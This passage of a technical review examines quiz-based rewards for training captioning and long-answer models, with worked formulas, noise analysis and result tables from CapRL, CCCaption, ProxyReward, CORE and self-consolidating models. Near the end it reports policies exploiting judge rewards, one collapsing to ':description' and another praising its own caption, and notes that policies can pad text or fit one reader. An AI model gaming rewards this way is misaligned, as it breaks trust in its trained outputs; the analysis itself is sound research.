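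The other half of CapRL's filter would remove most of the questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote them from what it already knew and is also the reader during training, so it could presumably answer most of them without reading the policy's text. The reward therefore relies on the reader following its instructions to use only that text and to answer "Not mentioned" when the text doesn't contain the answer.

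The key also reflects GPT-4o-mini's choices about what a good answer should include. An expert might answer a history question with a better explanation using different evidence, but score poorly because the expected names and events are missing. PROXYQA's human question writers made similar choices, but they checked one another's lists and could look things up.

### CCCaption's four question writers

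A single question writer can miss whole parts of a source, even while looking at it. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore used four vision models to write questions about images. They started with 140,000 images from 16 public datasets and kept about 44,000 after removing duplicates and damaged files.

For each image, a program picks one of the four models at random and asks it for questions. The program discards any that are invalid or unrelated to the image, adds the rest to a list, and repeats these steps until the list is long enough. It then measures the list's diversity and, if that is too low, removes the question that contributes least to it and collects more. The final set has about ten questions per image.

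The diversity measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each question:

V = (2 / (m(m − 1))) Σᵢ<ⱼ (sᵢⱼ − s̄)²

Here m is the number of questions, sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the embeddings of questions i and j, and s̄ is the average similarity over all pairs. V is the variance of the similarities, and the program requires it to be at least 0.1.

This is a strange way to measure diversity, because V is high when the similarities differ, even if some are very high. Three unrelated questions whose pairs all have a similarity of 0.1 get a V of 0 and fail. If two of them become near copies with a similarity of 0.9, V rises to 0.14 and the set passes. The variety in the final questions may come more from the four writers than from this formula.

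During training, the program samples five questions at a time. It gradually favours questions that can be answered from some captions but not others, since a question with the same result for every caption gives the policy no training signal. Without this sampling, the average of the coverage and accuracy scores on two benchmarks fell from 70.1 to 69.2.

Tang and colleagues also compared their questions with a set written by a single model in the style of CapRL. As in CapRL's tests, a text-only model answered benchmark questions from the captions:

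| Training questions | CharXiv (scientific charts) | InfoVQA (infographics) | MMMU (college subjects) | MMStar (general images) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 31.7 | 51.8 | 39.6 | 49.9 | 43.3 |
| CapRL-style | 32.9 | 51.9 | 41.0 | 50.5 | 44.1 |
| CCCaption, 8,000 images | 35.4 | 53.2 | 40.8 | 47.7 | 44.3 |
| CCCaption, 16,000 images | 35.7 | 52.9 | 40.3 | 50.8 | 44.9 |
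| CCCaption, 44,000 images | 37.0 | 55.2 | 41.1 | 50.5 | 45.9 |

The largest CCCaption set beat the CapRL-style questions by 1.9 points on average. Nearly all of that lead came from charts and infographics, and results on the other two benchmarks were almost identical. The amount of data also mattered, since the lead was only 0.2 points with 8,000 images. The ablation doesn't list the size of the CapRL-style set, so it's hard to say how much of the lead comes from having four question writers and how much from having more images.

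## The reader model and the score

Once the quiz is ready, the reader model answers it and a program marks the answers. Both steps add errors, some large enough to change which of two outputs scores higher.

### What the reader is told

CapRL's reader gets one caption and one multiple-choice question at a time. The prompt instructs it to answer "strictly based on the caption", even if prior knowledge or the question's wording makes the answer seem obvious. The question writer supplies four options, and the examples in the reader's prompt add a fifth for declining to answer.

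ProxyReward's reader model receives an entire long answer and one statement. It must explain its reasoning before choosing "True", "False" or "Not mentioned". The explanation makes every reply slower, but it probably helps when the evidence for a statement is spread across several paragraphs.

Both prompts rule out outside knowledge, but understanding any text requires some. CapRL's prompt allows answers based on whatever the caption "explicitly or implicitly states", yet its British flag example treats the flag's colours as unknown. The fluent library summary mentions borrowing on weekdays. Asked whether people can borrow books on a Sunday, one reader might answer "no" and another might decline to answer. Neither is clearly wrong, so a trainer who prefers one reply has to add an example to the prompt.

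Declining to answer normally scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. In ProxyReward, however, the prompt for the question writer also allows "Not Mentioned" as the correct answer to an item. Guo and colleagues describe all the answers in their key as true or false, but if the key did include any "Not Mentioned" items, even a blank page would earn marks for them. The effect is probably small, because most of the answers in the key are "true".

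### Marking the replies

A program can score multiple-choice and true-or-false replies by checking for an exact match with the key. The main technical risk is that the program fails to find the chosen letter or label in the reply, which is more likely when the reader model gives an explanation before its answer.

Short answers need a looser comparison. The usual measure of word overlap is called F1:

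F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of words in the reply that also appear in the key. Recall (R) is the share of words in the key that also appear in the reply. Suppose the question is when the library closed and the key is "3 March". The wrong reply "4 March" has a precision and recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.5. The correct reply "on the third of March" shares only "March" with the key, so its precision is 1/5 and its recall is 1/2. Its F1 is 0.29, lower than the wrong reply's.

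A grading model given the question, the key and the reply would grade this case correctly. But it might also accept "early March", which would weaken the incentive for a policy in training to give the exact day.

### What guessing adds

Suppose a text supports a share s of the answers, and the reader gets each of the others right with probability g. The expected score is

E[R] = s + (1 − s)g

If the text supports 60% of the answers and the reader picks at random among four options for the rest, the expected score is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70. The table compares this with other ways of handling missing answers:

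| When the text gives no answer, the reader… | Score if the text supports 60% | Score if the text supports 80% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| guesses among four options | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| guesses between two options | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| replies "true", with a key that is 90% "true" | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| declines | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Training depends on differences between outputs, so guessing does more harm by narrowing the gap between the two texts' scores than by inflating them. It multiplies the gap by 1 − g. With the mostly "true" key and a reader that defaults to "true", a blank page would score 0.90, and a much better text could score only slightly higher than a poor one.

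Telling the reader to answer only from the text, with an option to decline, is meant to bring g down to zero, but readers don't always comply. If the reader guesses on one in five of the questions the text doesn't answer and declines the rest, the text that supports 60% of the answers scores 0.62 with four options, 0.64 with two, and 0.67 with the mostly "true" key. The instruction therefore matters most for a key like ProxyReward's.

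A trainer can also correct for guessing afterwards:

R′ = (R − g) / (1 − g)

This correction turns a score of 0.70 with four options back into 0.60. Zhang and colleagues use it to compare tasks with different numbers of candidates. The correction makes scores easier to interpret, but it magnifies random errors as much as real differences, so it can't recover the precision lost to guessing. The value of g also needs checking. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the caption with a placeholder, two readers picked the right series out of four between 18% and 29% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance.

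### How much luck is in a score

Even a reader that never guesses gives a score that depends on which questions happen to be in the quiz. Let p be the probability that the reader correctly answers a random question of the kind the question writer produces. Each question then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent questions add up, so the total number of correct answers has a variance of Kp(1 − p). Dividing the total by K to get the score divides the variance by K². The typical error is the square root of the result:

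SE = √(p(1 − p) / K)

For p = 0.6, the error is 0.24 with 4 questions, 0.12 with 16 and 0.06 with 64. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

These figures understate the error because questions about one source are rarely independent. If a caption describes a chart's legend incorrectly, that mistake may lead to wrong answers on every question about the coloured lines. When every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (K − 1)ρ. With a correlation of only 0.1, the error for 64 questions is 0.17, which is larger than the error for 16 independent questions. Extra questions help most when they cover different parts of the source.

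ProxyReward has about 17 questions per prompt. Guo and colleagues report scores for a 7B model with an average of 50.65% and a standard deviation of about 12 points. Luck alone would produce the same spread if the model had an independent 50% chance of getting each question right. For an 8B Llama model, the standard deviation was 15 points, compared with 11 expected from luck. Some answers were surely better than others, but a single score is weak evidence of which ones.

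Competing outputs should therefore answer the same questions. The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(R_A − R_B) = Var(R_A) + Var(R_B) − 2Cov(R_A, R_B)

The last term is the covariance. It is zero if the two texts have separate quizzes, and positive if the reader model tends to get the same questions right and wrong with both texts. An unusually hard question on a shared quiz usually lowers both scores, so it affects their difference less than it would on separate quizzes.

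Suppose text A supports 70% of the possible questions and text B supports 60%. If each text gets a separate quiz of 16 questions, the typical error in the difference is 0.17, much larger than the real difference of 0.10. Now suppose both texts get the same 16-question quiz. If both support 55% of the possible questions, only A supports another 15%, and only B supports another 5%, the typical error falls to 0.11. Separate quizzes would need about 38 questions each to reach the same error.

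### Shuffled options and repeated answers

Language models can favour certain positions in a list of options. If a reader defaults to A when the caption doesn't help it answer, a useless caption gets full marks whenever the correct answer is A. Xing and colleagues therefore shuffle the options every time they give the reader a question. Shuffling makes this advantage random, and averaging over several replies reduces its effect.

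CapRL draws N questions at random from those available for the image, and the same question can come up more than once. The reward is the share of correct replies:

R(y) = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[A(y, shuffle(qⱼ)) = aⱼ]

Here qⱼ is the question in the j-th draw, and aⱼ is its correct answer. Xing and colleagues trained models with four values of N and compared their captions on five image benchmarks. For CapRL++, Xing and colleagues repeated the test on three video benchmarks:

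| Questions drawn per caption (N) | Image average | Video average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 47.6 | 45.7 |
| 4 | 48.4 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 48.3 | 45.7 |

Xing and colleagues attribute the weaker results with one draw (N = 1) to option bias, since the reader is given only one question, with its options in one order. They chose eight draws as the default for CapRL++ to make the reward more stable, although four did slightly better in both tests. The number of draws had a modest effect, and even with one draw the image average was 6.7 points above the untrained model's 40.6.

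Option bias is a plausible explanation, but the test doesn't isolate it, because a larger N also brings in more questions. If an image has three questions, one draw uses one of them, four draws cover 2.4 on average and eight cover 2.9. This would also explain why the benefit levels off. Eight draws can cover at most three different questions, so the sampling error is much larger than that of a quiz with eight questions.

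Another possible cause is that competing captions get different draws, which the formula doesn't rule out. At N = 1, one caption could then be scored on an easy question and another on a hard one. Training with a fixed question and varying only the order of the options would show how much option bias matters.

Zhang and colleagues control for position more thoroughly by putting the correct series in each of the four positions in turn and averaging the four results. A reader that always picks the first position then gives every caption a score of 0.25. With a single random shuffle, the same reader would give some useless captions 1 and others 0.

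Repeated replies also average out the reader's randomness. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the probability of the right answer equals the expected right-or-wrong score, so a trainer with access to the reader's probabilities can replace these repeats with one calculation. The trainer would still have to vary the order of the options.

### ProxyReward's "precision" score

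Guo and colleagues compared ProxyReward's usual score, accuracy, with one they call precision. After one round of training with accuracy, a 7B model scored 33.23% on Tan and Guo's PROXYQA test. With precision it scored 25.67%, below the 32.37% it had scored before any training. The 1.5B and 3B models scored about 10 points lower when trained with precision than with accuracy.

Guo and colleagues never define this precision score. It would usually mean the share of correct replies among the items that the reader marked "True" or "False", leaving out "Not mentioned". Such a score would favour texts that say little. An answer that addresses 2 of 17 items and gets both right would have a precision of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.12. An answer that gets 12 right, contradicts one and omits four would have a precision of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.71.

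The reported averages fit this definition. The 7B model's training answers averaged 84% for precision and 51% for accuracy, and precision should be higher if it ignores omissions. The lowest scores fit less well. With an answer key of only "true" and "false", precision under this definition can't be lower than accuracy for the same text, but Guo and colleagues list a "lowest mean" of 1.25% for precision and 28.19% for accuracy. These figures may come from different sets of answers, or precision may mean something else.

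The test favoured accuracy, whatever the definition. Tan and Guo designed PROXYQA to measure how informative and comprehensive a long answer is, and its score is also the share of all items that the reader gets right. A model trained to make fewer but safer statements would do badly on it even if its answers contained fewer errors. The comparison therefore supports using accuracy to reward coverage, but it does not show which score produces more truthful answers.

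### Choosing the reader

So far, the arithmetic has assumed that the reader finds every answer the text contains. A weak reader doesn't. If h is the probability that it finds an answer that is there, the expected score becomes

E[R] = sh + (1 − s)g

The expected score difference between two texts is then h − g times the difference in what they support. A stronger reader raises h, but it can also raise g, because it has more background knowledge and is better at inferring what the text leaves out. Suppose a small reader finds 80% of the answers in a text and supplies 5% of the missing ones, while a large reader finds 98% and supplies 30%. The small reader preserves 75% of the real difference between two texts and the large one preserves 68%, so the small reader would be the better choice even though it misses more of the answers in the text.

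The choice of reader model also affects what the policy learns to write. If a caption describes a yellow tram on a steep street with shop signs in Portuguese, a strong reader might correctly answer that the city is Lisbon, so the policy would have little reason to name it. A weak reader would need the caption to include the name. Similarly, if a summary gives an old price and a new one, a weak reader may also need it to state the increase. These additions could make the text easier for people to understand, or they could just make it longer.

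A trainer can estimate h by quizzing the reader on a text known to contain every answer. To estimate g, the trainer can remove the sentences with the answers and run the quiz again. This is a stricter test than using an empty text, because the reader can still infer missing answers from the remaining context.

Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of reader on their line-chart task. Given a reference caption and four series, a 14B reader scored 0.42 on one benchmark after correction for guessing, a 7B reader 0.26 and a 3B reader 0.11. They also trained a separate captioning model with each reader. Captions from the model trained with the 14B reader implied 40% of the reference captions on a second benchmark, compared with 29% with the 7B reader, 27% with the 3B reader and 30% for the untrained model.

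Training with the smaller readers still helped on that second benchmark. Captions from all three trained models let other readers identify the right series about 71% of the time, up from 55% before training. With a weak reader, the policy learned to tell similar series apart, but its descriptions of them did not become more like the references. A 3B reader may be adequate for CapRL even though it was too weak here, because matching words to lists of raw numbers is harder than finding a colour in a caption.

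Small readers save compute, which matters because training calls the reader so many times. In each training step, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight captions for each of 32 charts and called the reader four times per caption, for a total of 1,024 calls. They had made more than half a million calls by the step at which they saved their final model. CapRL uses a 3B text model as its reader, and Tang and colleagues use a 3B vision model to score completeness in CCCaption.

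A policy might also learn to write text that suits one particular reader. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues scored their captions with the training reader and four others. On one benchmark, training with their own reward raised identification by 12 points when measured with the training reader and by 9 to 16 points when measured with the others, so the improvement carried over to the other readers.

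Other comparisons depended heavily on the reader. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on a holistic judge's grades and another to imitate a larger model's captions. With the reader used in training, the two models scored almost the same, at 72% and 71%. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, the imitation model led by 19 points, 53% to 34%.

For this reason, it is better to evaluate a policy with a reader that took no part in its training. ProxyReward partly does this by training with GPT-4o-mini and testing with GPT-4o, though both come from OpenAI and may behave similarly. Xing and colleagues compute CapRL's benchmark averages with a fine-tuned version of the 3B model that was the reader in training. Those averages show that the captions became more useful to that model, but other readers might benefit less.

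## Training a model on quiz scores

CapRL uses quiz scores in GRPO, which compares several new captions of the same image at each training step. ProxyReward uses them in DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand.

### How GRPO uses the scores

Suppose the policy writes four captions of one image, and the quiz has eight questions. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) gives each caption an advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

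Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward for caption i, and std(R) is the standard deviation of the four rewards. Here the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.198.

| Caption | Correct answers | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 8 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.26 |
| B | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.63 |
| C | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.63 |
| D | 2 of 8 | 0.250 | −0.250 | −1.26 |

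The update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, and it pushes twice as hard on A and D as on B and C. The advantage applies to the whole caption, so if A has a clumsy sentence that didn't help answer any question, the update makes that sentence more likely too. This effect mostly cancels out over many images, as long as clumsy sentences are equally common in high-scoring and low-scoring captions.

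Cui, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, used GRPO to train a model that shortens documents. The quantity their training maximises is the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

ρᵢ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making caption A more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain, and neither does pushing D below 0.8 times its old probability. This limits how much one batch of noisy scores can change the model.

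D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. It is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. The penalty discourages changes that don't improve the score enough to justify the drift. This helps preserve fluency, which the quiz doesn't measure but the starting model already has. However, the penalty applies to useful changes as much as harmful ones, and it can be very small. Cui and colleagues set β to 0.001, so if each of the policy's outputs were 20 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, D would be about 3 and the penalty only 0.003. In the line-chart experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the penalty to zero.

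### When every output gets the same score

If all four captions get the same score, whether 0, 5 or 8 out of 8, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy then learns nothing from that image. Such ties are common with one question per image. If each caption has an independent 90% chance of passing, all four will pass 66% of the time.

Near-ties cause a different problem, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If the four captions score 5, 5, 5 and 4, the last one gets an advantage of −1.73, a larger penalty than caption D received for scoring four points below the best caption. A single misread question could cause that one-point difference.

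Zhang and colleagues used a close relative of GRPO that skips this division. It subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

G is the number of outputs in the group. Captions A to D would get 0.33, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.33, while the caption that scored one question lower than the others would get only −0.125. Small differences in score then lead to small updates.

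### CapRL's training setup

Xing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 75,000 images with GRPO and a KL penalty. They chose a small policy because they planned to use it to caption 5 million images as training data for other models. The reward needed no term for format, because the policy writes the caption without a separate reasoning section. Xing and colleagues don't report the group size, learning rate or weight of the KL penalty, which makes the run hard to reproduce exactly.

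The training images don't have to be the same kind as the images the model will later describe. In one test, Xing and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 charts, infographics and documents, and another on 20,000 natural images. Each model also improved on the kind of image it hadn't trained on.

CapRL++ has a more complicated reward because a video caption also has to say when things happen:

R = R_quiz + αR_format + βR_length

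R_quiz is the quiz score, and α and β are weights (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). Half of R_format is the share of timestamps that are valid, for example with an end no earlier than the start. The other half depends on whether the events are in chronological order. R_length is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. Yang, Xing and colleagues added this term to stop the policy from padding captions to cover more answers. But if every caption in a group is under 2,048 tokens, they all get the same length reward, so it doesn't affect their advantages. The policy can still gain by making a 300-token caption three times as long.

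The model was trained first on 100,000 images and then on about 20,000 videos, mostly under 30 seconds long. The image stage was meant to teach it to recognise what is in a scene before it had to follow events over time.

Adding rewards can also let one dominate. If quiz scores vary widely within a group and fluency scores barely vary, the advantages depend almost entirely on the quiz. *BalCapRL*, an Apple paper on image captioning, normalises each reward separately and reports better results than with ordinary GRPO.

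### DPO in ProxyReward

Guo and colleagues used DPO (direct preference optimization) to train six open models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. Each model wrote several answers to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.8 so that the answers would differ. GPT-4o-mini then scored each answer using the prompt's quiz of about 17 statements. Guo and colleagues favoured prompts whose answers varied most in score, because the model learns little from a prompt that it always answers well. For each remaining prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

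Training on a pair minimises this loss:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)])

y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. π gives an answer's probability under the model in training, and π_ref gives its probability under a fixed copy from the start of the round. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models are identical, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the better answer ten times as likely and the worse answer a tenth as likely. The loss then falls to 0.49.

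The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. It can fall even if both answers become less likely, as long as the worse answer's likelihood drops further. It also ignores the size of the score difference, so a pair with 12 and 5 correct responses out of 17 counts as much as a pair with 9 and 8. Choosing prompts whose answers have a wide spread of scores helps, but it also favours scores that are high or low by chance. If eight answers of equal quality each had an independent 50% chance of a correct response on each of 17 statements, the best and worst scores would differ by about 35 percentage points on average.

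After one round, the trained model replaces the reference copy and writes new answers to a different part of the prompt set, and the process repeats once. The second round brought small further gains for five of the six models. The main settings were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch | 2 pairs, accumulated over 8 steps |
| Passes through the pairs | 5 |
| Maximum answer length | 2,048 tokens |
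| Hardware | Four L40 GPUs |

Guo and colleagues don't report β or the number of answers sampled per prompt. Both matter because β controls how far the model can move from its reference copy, and sampling more answers makes the best and worst scores more extreme.

### CORE: summaries for a known question

*Less Is More* describes CORE, a system for answering questions from retrieved documents, where long documents increase the compute needed for each answer. Its policy is a compressor with 1.5 billion weights. Unlike CapRL's policy, the compressor gets the question in its prompt, along with five Wikipedia passages, and writes a summary of about two sentences. A model with 14 billion weights then answers the question from the summary. Only the compressor's weights change during training.

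The questions come from four existing datasets, and the reward is

R = EM + αF1

EM is 1 if the answer exactly matches the key and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. One question asks when the United States stopped drafting for the Vietnam War, and the key is "1973". With α = 0.5, "1973" earns 1.5, "in 1973" earns 0.33 and "late 1972" earns 0.

The compressor first learned to imitate summaries by DeepSeek-V3, a 671B model. Cui and colleagues kept a summary as an example if it improved the 14B model's answer compared with using no documents. If a summary made a correct answer worse, they replaced the summary with an empty text. They then trained the compressor with GRPO, using five summaries per question. This took about five hours on eight H20 GPUs.

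The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the key:

| What the 14B model reads | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.4 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 26.1 |
| All five passages | 38.0 | 64.1 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Summary, imitation only | 34.2 | 60.3 | 29.0 | 30.3 |
| Summary, GRPO only | 36.4 | 65.2 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| Summary, both stages | 41.0 | 65.6 | 33.7 | 36.7 |

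The final summaries averaged 32 to 49 tokens, compared with more than 700 for the passages, yet they led to more correct answers on all four datasets. They also outperformed the full passages when a Llama model not used in training answered the questions. GRPO contributed more than imitation, but imitation added about 5 points on Natural Questions and 2WikiMultihopQA.

The 14B model can answer more than half of the TriviaQA questions correctly from its own knowledge, without reading anything. For many of those questions, all five summaries probably pass, so the compressor learns nothing from those questions. This leakage does less harm here than in CapRL, because the aim is a correct final answer, wherever the knowledge comes from.

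The summaries also serve a narrower purpose than captions do. CORE's summary for the Vietnam question gives the right year, but adds that the draft system was "later updated to include draft priority numbers". According to the passages, officials were already assigning those numbers in 1972. The reward can't detect this mistake, because the only question is about the year.

### Quizzing a model after it has learned a passage

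Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, used quiz scores to train a model to store new information in its own weights. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, reads a passage and chooses up to 10 of its 28 layers. A program then trains small add-on matrices in those layers on the passage and on statements that follow from it. The updated model answers roughly five questions without seeing the passage, and a separate 7B model compares its answers with the answer key.

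The output is a list of layer numbers rather than prose, so this is a quiz-based reward only in a loose sense. The quiz tests what the weights have retained. The reward also includes a penalty for forgetting:

R = C − (λ/(t − 1)) Σₛ (bₛ − Cₛ)

C is the share of correct answers about the current passage, which is number t in the sequence. Cₛ is the same share for an earlier passage s, and bₛ is that share measured just after the model learned passage s. λ is the weight of the penalty, and the main version uses 1. Suppose one list of layers gives 60% on the new quiz but lowers the average on old quizzes by 25 points, while another gives 40% and lowers the average by 2 points. The second list gets the higher reward, 0.38 against 0.35.

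For each passage, the policy generates 10 lists, and the program tries an update with each and keeps the best one before moving on to the next passage. After 50 passages, the original policy trains on pairs of better and worse lists. The training method resembles DPO but aims for a fixed gap between the two lists' probabilities, because other methods tended to make the policy repeat a few lists.

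Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 100 new passages after two rounds of training:

| Method | Correct just after learning each passage | Correct on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, an earlier method, applied to one passage at a time | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always updating the last 10 layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| Chosen layers, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
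| Chosen layers, with the penalty | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The quiz-trained policy was far better than SEAL, and the penalty clearly reduced forgetting. But by the end, the model answered fewer questions correctly about the earlier passages than it had before learning any of them. Choosing which layers to update did no better on those passages than always updating the last 10.

After two more rounds of training, the policy produced only 5 different lists for the 100 passages, down from 82. Its accuracy just after learning each passage stayed at about 36%, so adapting the list to the passage may matter little once the policy has found a few good lists.

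### What each step costs

| System | Question writer | Reader | What training has to recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapRL | A 72B vision model that sees the image | A 3B text model | New captions and quiz answers at every step |
| ProxyReward | GPT-4o-mini, from memory | GPT-4o-mini | New answers and scores once per round |
| CORE | Existing question-answering datasets | A 14B model | New summaries and answers at every step |
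| Self-consolidating models | People, for the SQuAD dataset | The updated policy, without the passage | Ten updates per passage, each tested on every quiz so far |

The number of reader calls in a GRPO step is the number of prompts times the outputs per prompt times the questions per output. Zhang and colleagues' CapRL-style quiz had 3.2 questions per chart on average, so a batch of 256 captions (8 for each of 32 charts) needed about 820 reader calls. CapRL++'s default of eight questions per caption would raise the total to 2,048. Each step needs new calls because the updated policy writes new captions.

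ProxyReward needs one call per statement for each answer. With four answers per prompt, scoring the whole dataset of 156,506 statements would take about 626,000 calls. The five training passes over the resulting pairs need no further calls. Putting all 17 or so statements for a prompt into one call would reduce the number of calls, but the reader might then use one statement as evidence for another.

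Training a self-consolidating model takes much more compute for the amount of text involved. By the fiftieth passage, each of the 10 candidates has to answer about 250 questions. A full round requires 500 small training runs and about 64,000 answers, and the 7B grading model must check each answer. Processing 50 passages took 4.3 hours.

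## Quiz rewards compared with holistic judge scores

ProxyReward (Guo et al.) and CapRL (Xing et al.) each trained the same starting models with a quiz and with a holistic judge's overall score. The quiz-trained models did better on average in every case. But the design of both tests favoured the quiz, and later work suggests that the judges could have been stronger.

### The judge in ProxyReward

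GPT-4o-mini was the judge as well as the quiz reader, so the scoring model was the same in both conditions. As a judge, it saw the user's question and one answer, but no reference text. Training used DPO with the same settings as for the quiz. The table shows each model's accuracy on Tan and Guo's PROXYQA test, in percent:

| Model | Untrained | Trained with the judge | Quiz, one round | Quiz, two rounds |
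|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.30 | 12.88 | 22.10 | 21.54 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.00 | 16.69 | 27.58 | 28.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.37 | 25.73 | 33.23 | 35.07 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.49 | 11.84 | 19.97 | 20.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.16 | 21.16 | 26.96 | 28.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.02 | 23.43 | 29.38 | 30.11 |

All six judge-trained models scored lower than their untrained versions, by 1.6 to 10.3 points. Two rounds of quiz training raised all six models above their untrained versions, by 1.5 to 5.1 points. For five of the six, the gap between the two methods comes more from the judge lowering scores than from the quiz raising them. Quiz training raised Qwen2.5-7B slightly above GPT-4 Turbo (33.94) but not above GPT-4o-mini (37.57), which wrote the quizzes.

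In their discussion of the Llama models, Guo and colleagues mistakenly give the untrained scores as the judge-trained ones, so they understate the quiz's lead over the judge. They put it at 1.59, 3.43 and 5.09 points, but it was 8.24, 7.43 and 6.68 according to their results table.

The judge sometimes gave almost every answer the same high score. Although it was prompted to be strict and to reserve 9 and 10 for exemplary answers, it gave answers from Qwen2.5-3B an average of 99.02%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. On the quiz, the same model's answers averaged 49.12%, with a standard deviation of about 12. When most answers have nearly full marks, the choice of a best one for a DPO pair is close to arbitrary. The highest-scoring answers averaged 99.92% and the lowest-scoring ones 78.88%. Training on pairs like these can teach a policy to avoid its occasional failures, but it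 teaches little about improving an ordinary answer.

That can't be the whole explanation. The judge's scores averaged 73.00% for the 1.5B model and 62.42% for the 7B model, which left plenty of room to distinguish better answers from worse ones, yet both models got worse. The averages are also odd, because the judge gave the lowest scores to the 7B model, which was the best of the three Qwen models on PROXYQA before training. Either the judge was responding to something other than content, or the scores for the 3B model have some technical fault.

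Each Qwen model trained with the "precision" version of the quiz reward scored within a point of the judge-trained model of the same size. That reward used a quiz and a reader, so the damage wasn't limited to judge rewards. Precision probably ignores omissions. If so, the simplest explanation is that neither reward gave the policy enough incentive to cover the expected points.

PROXYQA measures only that coverage. Guo and colleagues don't report the length of the judge-trained answers or ask people to compare them with the others, so the judge-trained answers could have been shorter and clearer but less complete, or worse in every way.

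### The judges in CapRL

Xing and colleagues tried two judges, each with 3 billion weights. One was UnifiedReward, a model built for scoring images and text, and the other was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model that the policy started from. Both were given the image along with the caption. To compare the resulting captions, a text-only model used them to answer questions from 11 benchmarks:

| Captioning model | ChartQA (charts) | InfoVQA (infographics) | MMStar (general images) | MathVision (maths problems) | Average of all 11 |
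|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 65.6 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 22.6 | 39.9 |
| Trained with UnifiedReward | 54.9 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 24.5 | 38.4 |
| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge | 71.4 | 49.3 | 47.7 | 24.1 | 42.5 |
| Trained with the quiz | 80.5 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 23.4 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 80.2 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 24.5 | 48.3 |

UnifiedReward was trained on many captions from image-generation datasets, which are usually short and mention only the main objects. Xing and colleagues think this made it score short captions higher. During training, the policy's captions got steadily shorter until it wrote only ":description". The tested model probably comes from an earlier point in the run, because its captions were enough to answer 54.9% of the ChartQA questions. Its printed caption for a Pew survey chart is a normal paragraph that mentions that the chart has figures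 for different education levels and political leanings, but leaves most of them out.

The other judge had the opposite bias. For the same chart, the policy trained on its scores wrote ten numbered points and then several paragraphs about the caption itself, calling it "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image". The caption also wrongly gives 51% for people aged 50 to 64 instead of 92%. The judge could have checked this against the image, but evidently its scores didn't penalise such errors enough. Even so, training with this judge raised the average by 2.6 points, compared with 8.4 for the quiz.

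About 60% of the quiz's lead over the better judge comes from the four benchmarks on charts and infographics. On MathVision, both judge-trained models did slightly better than the quiz-trained one. The shortened captions from the UnifiedReward run also scored higher than the untrained model's captions on MathVision and three other benchmarks, so scores there probably depend little on the caption.

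### How the tests favoured the quiz

Both groups measured success with another quiz, much like the one they had used in training. The quiz reward had therefore trained models for this kind of test, while the judge scores had trained them for a broader and vaguer goal. The results are good evidence that a quiz reward improves scores on new questions more than these judges did, but much weaker evidence that the writing was better overall.

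CapRL's comparison was also unequal because a 72B model wrote the quiz, while the judges were 3B models. Filtering reduced this advantage by leaving mostly questions that a 3B vision model could answer from the image. Still, the quiz reward relied on answers from a much stronger model than either judge.

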